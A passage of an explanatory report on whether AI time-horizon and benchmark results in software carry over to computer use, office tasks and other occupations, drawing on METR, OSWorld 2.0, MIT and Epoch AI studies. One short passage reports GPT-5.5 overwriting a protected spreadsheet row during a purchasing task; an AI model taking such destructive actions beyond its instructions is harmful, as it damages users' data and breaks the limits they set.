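The untested work also differs systematically from the tested work. Wang and colleagues attribute the concentration on software to convenience, since benchmark makers prefer tasks with clear instructions and easily verified results. Work without those features is harder to turn into a test and may also be harder for an agent to learn.

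## Time horizons measured outside software

Measuring time horizons on other kinds of work can show whether METR's results hold there. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimates them for nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's driving software. METR ran almost no new experiments. It chose benchmarks that had published scores for many leading models and whose tasks it could time, at least roughly, for people.

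### METR's nine benchmarks

| Data | What the AI does | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | Notes by two experts per question |
| MATH | Solves competition problems | Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Solves problems in the style of a US school competition | Estimates based on the exam's three-hour limit |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves short programming puzzles | Kwa's own typical times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
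| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in open-source software | Estimates collected by OpenAI |
| WebArena | Carries out tasks on websites | Records of people doing the tasks |
| OSWorld | Operates desktop programs | Length of human demonstrations |
| RLBench | Controls a robot arm in simulation | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Answers questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla FSD | Drives a car | Distance between drivers' interventions |

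These times are much less reliable than those for METR's own suite, and some of them don't measure the same thing. The AIME gives school students three hours for 15 problems. Kwa assumed that the hardest problem takes five times as long as the easiest, which puts the hardest at about 24 minutes. He then divided each problem's time by the share of good competitors who would solve it, to estimate the total time people would need if they took turns until one succeeded. Only one in ten would solve the last problem, so it counts as a task of about four hours, although nobody works on it for that long. METR did not make this correction for its own suite, because many people failed those tasks for reasons that don't apply to models. It concedes that its software horizons may therefore look short by comparison.

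On science questions, contest mathematics and coding, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On METR's own suite, which was in the middle of this group, the horizon was about 100 minutes and doubled about every four months. Horizons for visual computer use (work in a browser or on a desktop) were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved far more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields.

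METR measured self-driving differently, counting an hour without the driver taking over as success at an hour-long task. The data came from surveys and apps that record how far owners travel between interventions. If the system fails on average once every k minutes, at a constant rate, its chance of driving t minutes without a failure is e^(−t/k). This falls to 50% when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that needs help every 100 minutes on average has a horizon of 69 minutes. Owners may switch the system on only where they trust it, which would lengthen the measured horizon. Kwa also thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. The slow rate of 0.6 doublings a year therefore describes Tesla's system rather than the best self-driving available.

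The choice of fields limits what the study can show about the economy. METR points out that the benchmarks mostly omit the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. People may also build benchmarks in fields where they expect AI to improve soon, which would make progress look more uniform than it is.

### How much depends on the slope

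METR's time-horizon formula has two unknowns for each model, the horizon h and the slope β. When a benchmark has separate results for easy, medium and hard tasks, METR can find the pair of values that best fits them. Many benchmarks have only an overall published score, which isn't enough to determine both, so METR sets β to 0.6, roughly its average in the software suite, and finds the horizon at which the predicted average score equals the real one. For multiple-choice tests, METR also allows for the points a model would get by guessing.

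A simple example shows how much depends on that 0.6. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people 10 minutes, an early model scores 30%, and a model released two years later scores 90%.

| Assumed β | Horizon at 30% | Horizon at 90% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 minutes | 27 hours | 2.4 months |
| 0.6 | 3.8 minutes | 2.1 hours | 4.7 months |
| 1.2 | 6.1 minutes | 36 minutes | 9.5 months |

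The early model's horizon varies by a factor of about four. The later model's varies by a factor of 45 because the later model's score is further from 50%. The doubling time is proportional to the slope, β. A benchmark score gives the rise in a model's odds of success, and β converts that rise into doublings of task length, so halving β doubles the apparent number of doublings and halves the doubling time.

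METR tested the shortcut on benchmarks for which it had results for individual tasks. On its own suite, horizons inferred from overall scores alone were usually within 25% of the original estimates and always within a factor of two. The shortcut was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than the assumed 0.6, and it exaggerated both the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini and the growth rate. METR had no results for individual tasks on the two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, so its conclusion that computer use lags far behind but improves about as fast rests on an assumed slope. No plausible slope would close the gap, but the growth rate is much less certain.

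### When longer tasks are not harder

A time horizon means little if longer tasks are barely harder than shorter ones. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis when more than half the models have a slope below 0.25. Below that slope, the odds of success fall by a factor of less than 1.28 each time task length doubles.

Video question answering did not meet this criterion. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in the two groups last one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14. Extending the curve puts the model's 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, although the longest video in the benchmark lasts only an hour.

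Part of the trouble is that a video can be much longer than the time a person needs to answer a question about it, since they can skip through an hour-long film to find one scene. METR therefore tried CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the result was compatible with no effect. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning, since the questions are about as long either way.

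Price does not predict success on SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming jobs. This is more puzzling because the skills involved seem close to those in METR's suite. Clients may pay for things other than difficulty, such as urgency, or for tedious work that is easy for a model. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" in dollars and suggests reporting the share of the available money that a model earns, or its average score.

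In both cases the researchers had only a substitute for human working time, so neither shows that working time is a bad measure of difficulty. GPQA Diamond gives a more direct reason for doubt, because its times come from experts who answered the questions. Questions that took the experts longer seem harder for weaker models, but the best models do about equally well on short and long ones, so METR couldn't measure their horizons reliably.

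### A gap in level and a lag in time

A fifty-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, agents reach any given horizon in computer use about 23 months after they reach it in software. For METR's range of 40- to 100-fold, the lag is 21 to 27 months, which agrees with METR's estimate of about two years.

A field whose horizon doubles every 20 months, as Tesla's did, has no such fixed lag behind a field whose horizon doubles every four months. The ratio between the two horizons grows by 2.4 doublings, or about fivefold, each year. Chess is an extreme case in the other direction. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) reports his colleague Tamay Besiroglu's argument that a chart based on chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Converting chess ratings to hours is speculative, but nobody could have used those programs'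 chess performance to predict when computers would be able to answer email.

METR had little evidence on whether fields with short horizons catch up, stay a constant distance behind or stagnate, because computer use was the only such field in its study. It suggested that inaccurate mouse clicks might explain the short horizons there, since more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld involved them. It seems better vision could solve that problem, but agents did similarly badly on WebArena when they received the page as text and didn't need to find anything on a screen.

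### Computer use since 2025

OSWorld's tasks are short, with a median human completion time of 112 seconds, according to Ho. He reports that people complete about 73% of them. In May 2025 the best agent scored 42.5%, and he expected scores above 85% by the end of the year. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% in June 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. Ho's date was somewhat too early, but agents had passed the human score within about a year.

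The paper mainly introduces a much harder successor with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, an agent has to file an expense claim through an old-fashioned web portal. The agent reads the rules in a PDF, collects receipts from an email account, checks them against bank records, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the records also contradict each other, and the agent should then ask the user what to do.

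A program checks an average of 27 details of the final result, with a language model judging a small part of the output. This produces two very different scores. As *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves by exploring new software, defines them for a task score sᵢ between 0 and 1 and N tasks:

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

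An agent that gets nine-tenths of every task right has a partial score of 90 and a full completion rate of zero. (*RSIAgent* reports results for only 82 of the 108 tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those for the whole set.)

The best agent in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The two measures can rank models differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% vs. 48.9%) but fully completed fewer tasks (13.0% vs. 18.2%). METR's horizons and the original OSWorld both use pass-or-fail scores, so only the full completion rate is comparable with them.

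These results allow a rough test of METR's expectation. The next table treats every task as having its benchmark's median length, which for the original OSWorld is 155 seconds after METR's correction for people who failed. The last two columns both estimate the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.8.

| Assumed β | Best agent, May 2025 (OSWorld) | Opus 4.8, June 2026 (OSWorld-Verified) | Opus 4.8, June 2026 (OSWorld 2.0) |
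|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 minutes | 109 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 0.6 | 1.8 minutes | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1.2 | 2.2 minutes | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |

With METR's slope of 0.6, the short and long tasks give almost the same computer-use horizon for Opus 4.8, 17 and 20 minutes respectively. With the other slopes, the two estimates differ widely. The horizon grew from about 2 minutes to about 17 in a little over a year, doubling roughly every four months. Claude Opus 4.6, released a few months before Opus 4.8, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, nearly 40 times as long. Computer use therefore seems to have improved as fast as software without catching up, much as METR expected.

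The agreement may be partly luck. METR warns that estimating a slope from two benchmarks is unreliable when their tasks differ in more than length. *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately selects tasks with hidden information, conflicting records and changing instructions. If those features explain part of the fall from 83.5% to 20.6%, length matters less than a slope of 0.6 implies. Mistakenly using the partial score would give Opus 4.8 a horizon of two hours, six times the horizon based on full completion.

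Results within the new benchmark also suggest that length is only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes. But among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, *OSWorld 2.0* counts only 11.1% as easy and 44.4% as hard, based on the average partial scores of five models. If the percentages refer to all 108 tasks, this group has only nine tasks, one of which was easy.

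In one booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent chooses where to click from a screenshot and misses because the advertisement has since moved. Agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but their success was less closely related to how long people take. The paper concludes that trends in time horizons on software tasks carry over only partly to general computer use.

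Coding ability helps agents here. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, so it often didn't use the screen at all. This worked when a program's data had a clear structure, but it could also cause damage. In one purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

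Physical work may be further behind. In his note for METR, Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The best software horizons in the second half of 2025 were several hours, roughly a hundred times longer. He gives the coffee figure in a single line, and one household chore can't show how fast robots are improving. Cybersecurity is a poor test of whether software results carry over to other work, because METR's software suite already includes it.

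### Office tasks that workers graded

Programs still check most of the results in computer-use benchmarks, but *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study by the MIT FutureTech research group, asked people to judge written answers to tasks from their own occupations. The title refers to two ways AI might improve. In the crashing wave, success falls steeply with task length, so a better model suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a length that earlier models nearly always failed. In the rising tide, success barely changes with task length, so better models improve gradually on short and long tasks alike.

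The researchers began with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and kept the 63% for which GPT-4 judged that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 turned these into self-contained assignments of about 150 words. In a five-minute example, a waiter has to split a restaurant bill three ways with discounts and two tax rates. In a week-long example, the task is to plan a nine-month training programme for future managers. The study used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 and limited each answer to 700 words.

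The raters were workers in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. Each rated five answers to an assignment on a scale from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without changes, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's quality, and a 9 meant it exceeded it. After discarding about 43% of the data in quality checks, the researchers had 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 O\*NET tasks.

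Raters gave 60% of the answers at least a 7. On the fitted curve, that share falls surprisingly little as tasks get longer, from about 70% for five-minute tasks to about 53% for tasks that take a 40-hour week. Over the same range, METR's formula for a coding agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 gives a success rate that falls from 94% to 7%.

In the study, the log odds of success fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length. That is 0.08 per doubling, far below the 0.25 at which METR stops calculating horizons. The researchers also fitted METR's data and found a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times as steep as in their own data. METR's usual slope is steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling or about 2 per tenfold increase, perhaps because METR fits each agent separately and fitting strong and weak agents together flattens the curve.

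The horizons implied by the study's curves show why METR has its rule.

| Quality the answer had to reach | Share of answers | Task length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60.0% | about 100 hours |
| Average worker (8 or more) | 49.7% | about 2.6 hours |
| Better than average (9) | 27.0% | about 0.2 seconds |

Raising the standard for success by one point on a nine-point scale cuts the horizon from two and a half working weeks to one morning, and raising it by another point cuts the horizon to a fraction of a second. The models' answers are the same in every row. When the success rate barely depends on task length, a small change in that rate greatly changes the length at which models succeed half the time.

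The same problem affects estimates of the rate of progress. The researchers calculate that the length of task the leading models can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most estimates for software. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, this moderate gain produces a very short doubling time. The researchers point this out and prefer to measure progress by success rates. If the trend continued, the leading models would produce minimally sufficient answers to 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030. The researchers describe this as an upper bound because computing power and algorithms may improve more slowly.

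### Why the curve is so flat

The curve may be flat because of the kind of work being measured. METR's tasks often have a long chain of steps in which one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, whereas a training plan with a weak paragraph can still be usable. The MIT researchers favour an explanation of this kind, noting that METR's software tasks have more clearly determined answers. They also rule out some other explanations. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data changes its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99, and errors in the workers' estimates of task length could explain the difference only if they were implausibly large, with a median factor of 5.5.

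The kind of work is not the whole explanation, because the study's computing tasks do not have a much steeper curve than its other tasks. Their slope is 0.29 per tenfold increase in task length, compared with 0.28 for management and 0.27 overall. Office support has a flatter slope of 0.14, and in about half of the job families the effect of length is too small to distinguish from zero. Occupation matters somewhat, but the effect of length on computing tasks in this format is much closer to its effect on management tasks than to its effect on METR's coding tasks.

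The format is a likely reason. In one computing assignment, a network administrator has to plan a training session on a new login system, and the model only has to write the plan. A person might need a week to design a management training programme, with meetings, budgets and revisions, but the model can write at most 700 words about it. The model is then graded on a short description of the job, even though the human time is measured for the whole job. The researchers argue that the word limit should have hurt models most on long tasks and so made the curve steeper. That would be true if raters expected a week's worth of output. But everyone saw the same short assignment, so raters may have judged the answers by what a page or two could reasonably contain.

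Grading by eye probably flattens the curve further, because raters may miss more faults in answers to long assignments, which would make those answers look nearly as good as answers to short ones. A waiter can check every sum on a restaurant bill, and one rater did notice that a model had charged too much for the calamari, but nobody can tell from a page of text whether a nine-month programme would produce better managers. Random grading errors would also flatten the curve, since they pull all success rates towards the middle.

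The study is therefore good evidence that models can write acceptable answers to a wide range of occupational questions, including questions about long projects. It is much weaker evidence that they could carry out those projects. The researchers acknowledge excluding work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

### Success rates in real conversations

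Records of actual use avoid some of these problems because people bring their own work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million transcripts from its API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Both samples date from one week in November 2025. Claude itself estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether it had succeeded.

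Success rates were lower on tasks that take people longer, much as in METR's data, and Anthropic presents the results as a complement to METR's time horizons. The averages for different groups suggest that much besides task length affected success.

| Group | Average human time | Judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude.ai conversations | 3.1 hours | 67% |
| Software development on Claude.ai | 3.3 hours | 61% |
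| Everyday personal tasks on Claude.ai | 1.8 hours | 78% |
| API transcripts | 1.7 hours | 49% |

The API tasks took people slightly more than half as long as the Claude.ai tasks, yet Claude succeeded at them much less often. Appel and colleagues suggest that Claude.ai users can explain what they meant, correct mistakes and try again, whereas each API record contains only one request and reply. Some of those replies come from the middle of a longer job, so Claude may have judged an intermediate step as if it were the whole task. Success on Claude.ai is partly due to the user, who may have divided a three-hour task into ten-minute pieces and checked each one. METR's horizons, by contrast, measure what an agent can do without help.

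Using Claude as the judge adds another uncertainty. Appel and colleagues compared its judgements with a human researcher's on a small number of conversations, and found them good enough to show the direction of a difference but not its exact size. A model may also miss an error when grading for the same reason it made the error. Transcripts also rarely show what happened afterwards, such as whether a client accepted the contract or the repaired program crashed the next day.

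Users also choose which tasks to bring. Suppose Claude could complete 20 out of every 100 day-long tasks in some occupation. If people try only the 40 that look most promising, and Claude can complete 16 of those, its measured success rate is 40%, twice its rate on all the tasks. People have less reason to be selective with five-minute tasks, because a failed attempt takes so little time. This selection makes measured success fall less steeply with task length than it would in a random sample of work, and the effect can change as users learn what a model is good at. If people respond to a better model by attempting harder tasks, the measured success rate may not rise.

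## Whether better coding scores go with better scores elsewhere

Most benchmarks lack the data on how long tasks take humans that is needed to calculate a time horizon, but they have scores for many models. Researchers can use these scores to check whether the models that do better at coding also do better at other tasks, as they should if ability is largely general.

The rank correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI calculated it for every pair among 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Epoch AI takes the small difference as a sign that a common factor affects scores across categories.

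The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Early studies of language models disagreed about how many abilities the models had. According to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, using 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in 2024, using 591. The count depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when another factor is only noise.

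### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have taken every test, so a plain average of a model's scores would depend on which tests it happened to take. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, enough to fill about a fifth of the table. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together:

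score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. Fitting finds the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, and each model's C is its score on the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer Bayesian version, which also gives uncertainty ranges.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 50% on it, a model at 160 should score 73%, and a model at 130 should score 12%. If the benchmark's questions were all about equally hard, its slope would be larger, and scores would climb from near zero to near 100% over a narrower range of ECI.

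The formula has the same shape as METR's, but Ho and colleagues infer difficulty from the models' own scores instead of human working time, so no point on the ECI scale corresponds to human ability. ECI scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 160 is half as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain was associated with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

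### What one number leaves out

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues identify two benchmarks that it fits badly: GeoBench, which involves images, and SWE-bench Verified, the standard test of bug fixing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, the Gemini models did better than predicted, while several Claude models did worse.

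SWE-bench Verified scores also predicted METR's time horizons poorly, although both are based on software tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between models' general capability scores and the logarithm of their horizons, using about 60% of the models METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The general score, a broad average across benchmarks, accounted for 85% of the variation in horizons. The 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test accounted for a median of 62%, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. Some of these tests involve only about ten models, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the general score still predicted horizons better than SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark.

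In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025), Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for further abilities. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar across science, mathematics and coding, so it amounts to a general score.

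The second component was barely large enough to distinguish from noise. Models score high on it if they do well at operating a computer and at The Agent Company, a benchmark of simulated office work, but badly at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is how the component got its name. Burnham filled gaps in his table with the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

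Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. Claude's advantage in software engineering appears in most generations. Its shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, and is less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Burnham describes two possible reasons for the general component. In what he calls the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters a lot for work that nobody is training models to do, because only in the deep world would models get better at it as they got better at coding.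 Burnham thinks the second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, and that the money developers spend on training data for particular industries is better evidence.

Ho and colleagues found mild evidence to the contrary. They estimated the models' capability separately from nine benchmarks on which leading companies report scores and ten on which they do not. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first set, which is less than three months of progress at the rate they measured, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. If companies had trained narrowly for the benchmarks they report, the gap should have been larger. But the unreported benchmarks include games, puzzles and creative writing, and little that resembles a job.

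### Why newer models make skills look related

Newer models are better at almost everything, which limits what any of these correlations can show. The invented scores below are for eight models, four from 2024 and four from 2026, on a coding test and a contract-drafting test.

| Model | Year | Coding | Contracts | Coding, relative to year's average | Contracts, relative to year's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
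| A | 2024 | 20 | 25 | −5 | −5 |
| B | 2024 | 20 | 35 | −5 | +5 |
| C | 2024 | 30 | 25 | +5 | −5 |
| D | 2024 | 30 | 35 | +5 | +5 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 65 | −5 | −5 |
| F | 2026 | 70 | 75 | −5 | +5 |
| G | 2026 | 80 | 65 | +5 | −5 |
| H | 2026 | 80 | 75 | +5 | +5 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.95 across all eight models, but zero among the models from either year alone. Coding scores would not help a law firm choose among the four 2026 models, because one of the two with the best coding scores drafts contracts well and the other drafts them badly. The high overall correlation shows only that both skills improved between 2024 and 2026, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

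Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures, using METR's time horizons as the example. Those time horizons cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

To remove the effect of release date, researchers can compare models released at about the same time or subtract the time trend, as the last two columns of the table do. Zhu subtracted the trend from scores that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, had published by 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A configuration is a model at one setting, so the same model can appear several times with different amounts of reasoning. Before the adjustment, the general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date alone explained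 about half of the differences between models on that factor.

Zhu then fitted a line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. The general factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, with a 95% interval for the change from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. With one row per model, the fall was 24 points. The same adjustment would remove the general factor from the invented table, so the real correlations are not only a result of scores rising over time.

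Some of the remaining general factor may come from model size. Companies sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and the small ones are worse at most things. Including training compute did not reduce the general factor further, though Zhu knew it for only 58 configurations. But in a study by Kearns that Zhu describes, removing the effect of model size from an older leaderboard lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Knowing that the best models beat the small ones doesn't help a customer choose among several companies' best models.

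### From coding to occupational benchmarks

Zhu's data allow a closer look at GDPval, OpenAI's occupational benchmark. When the analysis uses three factors instead of one and removes the time trend, the coding tests fall under different factors. The numbers below are loadings, which show how strongly a benchmark's scores rise with each factor.

| Benchmark | Agent factor | Academic factor |
|---|---|---|
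| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 1.01 | −0.12 |
| GDPval (occupational tasks) | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| SciCode (programming for research) | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.01 | 0.95 |

GDPval scores correlate with scores on coding tests in which an agent works through many steps, while SciCode scores correlate mostly with scores on exam questions. GDPval may therefore depend more on skill at working as an agent than on skill at writing code. Burnham's second component, which has high weights for office work and computer use, fits this reading. So does *APTBench* (2025), a paper on testing models before they have finished training. It reports that scores on general tests, including one of short coding problems, may be poor predictors of how the finished model does on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench or simulated customer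 service. The link may be weak partly because leading models now score nearly the same on the general tests.

The separation into three factors is tentative. The statistical rule Zhu chose in advance supported only one factor, the three factors overlap heavily, and the interval for GDPval's loading runs from 0.44 to 0.99.

Zhu's second test, which is closer to what a buyer would want to know, hides all the scores on one benchmark and predicts them from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that Zhu calls economic (GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 and two tests of customer service), the average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with the simple linear methods that fitted best, but worse with two more flexible methods.

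The 77% partly reflects the time trend, which is still in these scores. Release date and model size alone accounted for 46%, so the average explains a little over half of the rest. The other eleven benchmarks include the remaining economic ones, and Zhu did not try predicting GDPval with all of those left out. A prediction from coding scores alone would probably be worse.

The size of the errors gives a rough idea of how often the model with the lower predicted score actually does better. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures the spread among all 96 configurations. If the errors for two models are independent and follow a bell curve, this happens about 7% of the time when the predictions are one standard deviation apart, 23% when they are half a standard deviation apart, and 44% when they are a tenth apart. Leading models released in the same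 season are often close together, so choosing between them based on other benchmarks may be little better than a coin toss.

Some models' scores differ from their predicted scores by much more than the typical error. Grok 4.3 without its reasoning mode scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that fell furthest short. A benchmark closer to the work in question might reveal such cases. Wan and colleagues, whose 2026 study Zhu summarises, built tests for particular occupations. In most comparisons, these tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, though the study had only ten models.

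There is even less evidence for APEX-Agents, which uses tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. Zhu left it out because only 26 configurations had a score. Zhu did not consider the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects. Coding results therefore support only a rough ranking of models in other fields. They can separate this year's best models from those of two years ago, but they are weak evidence about which of this year's models is best at office work.

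### Why correlations do not give a rate

A correlation between two sets of scores does not show whether they improve at the same rate. If coding scores rose by 20 points a year and contract-drafting scores rose by 2, the two could still correlate perfectly. Zhu removed any such difference at the start by rescaling every benchmark to the same average and spread.

Epoch AI's indexes for single fields also can't show that a field as a whole is advancing faster. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the way Epoch AI scales the software and mathematics indexes makes them rise at the same overall pace as the general one. They can still show that one company's models have moved ahead in a field. Even on the general index, equal steps may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not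 be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures how closely success follows release date when models have a large computing budget. It compares models in pairs and subtracts the share of pairs in which the newer model did worse from the share in which it did better. The result was 0.87 on Terminal-Bench, 0.41 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. If there were no ties, the newer model did better in 93%, 71% and 53% of pairs respectively. Progress on coding tests evidently did not bring steady progress on HealthBench. But the two software benchmarks differ from each other by more than SWE-Bench Pro differs from HealthBench, so the divide between coding and other work doesn't fully explain the results.

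### One leading model, very different levels

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the best scores on three occupational benchmarks in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led on APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, while GPT-5.2 Pro had the best official GDPval score. When Artificial Analysis ran GDPval with its own method, however, Opus 4.6 scored well above another version of GPT-5.2, so Brand and Burnham suspect that Opus 4.6 might have beaten the official record too. Opus 4.6 may therefore have been the best model on all three benchmarks.

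The levels were far apart. The third column below applies METR's formula, with its usual slope of 0.6, to the software horizon of about 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Average human time | Predicted from software horizon | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 83% | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 61% | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 32% | 4% |

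Predictions from the software horizon are far too high for two of the benchmarks and too low for the third. They are also highest for the shortest tasks, but models did best on the seven-hour ones. Uncertainty about the horizon can't explain these errors, since even at 5.3 hours, the lower end of METR's interval, the formula predicts 70% on APEX-Agents and 19% on the Remote Labor Index.

The comparison is crude because it treats every task as having the average length and the benchmarks define success differently. For example, a GDPval result counts as a success if judges think it is at least as good as a professional's, whereas the makers of APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for models. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the software connecting the models to their tools lowered the models' scores on APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. But all these differences are part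 of why it is hard to predict the level of performance in one field from results in another.

A general score such as the ECI isn't enough to predict a model's score in an untested field, because under the ECI formula that score also depends on the difficulty and slope of the field's benchmark. If two untested fields have difficulties of 150 and 180, both with a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 160 will score 73% in the first and 12% in the second, even though models will rank in the same order in both.

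A few low scores are not enough to show how difficult a field is. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model does badly. Such scores also make it hard to estimate the slope, which determines how much models must improve to reach a given score. With a slope of 0.2, going from 4% to 50% on the Remote Labor Index would take 16 ECI points, somewhat less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. With a slope of 0.1, it would take 32.

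## Work that a program can check and work that needs judgement

Coding ability may improve faster than other abilities because a company can turn almost any coding test into training. The main technique is reinforcement learning in which a program, not a person, scores the model's attempts. No program can score a lawyer's advice or a choice of research project in the same way. METR's chart overstates progress in most other work if what models learn from checkable tasks is useful only on similar tasks, but coding results are a better guide to that progress if the skills carry over.

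### From a test to a training signal

Training on a checked task has four steps, which a company repeats across many thousands of tasks:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, with varying results.
2. A program tests each attempt, for example by running the edited code or comparing a final answer with the correct one.
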